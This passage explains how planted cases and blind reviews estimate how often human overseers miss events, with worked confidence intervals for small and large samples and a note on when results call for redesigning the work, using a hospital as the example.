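Planted cases and blind reviews can give a better estimate of the miss rate, because the employer learns about some events independently of the overseer, but the estimate still needs a reasonable number of events. If an overseer misses 8 of 20 planted cases, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. With 80 misses out of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. A small hospital might have to combine results from all its staff, and it could then tell whether the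 arrangement works but not which individuals are struggling.

Measurement reduces omission errors only if it changes what people or their employers do. Telling overseers about the measurement could help by making them accountable for what they miss. The results could also show that nobody can do the job well in the time available, in which case the employer would need to redesign the work rather than discipline the overseer.
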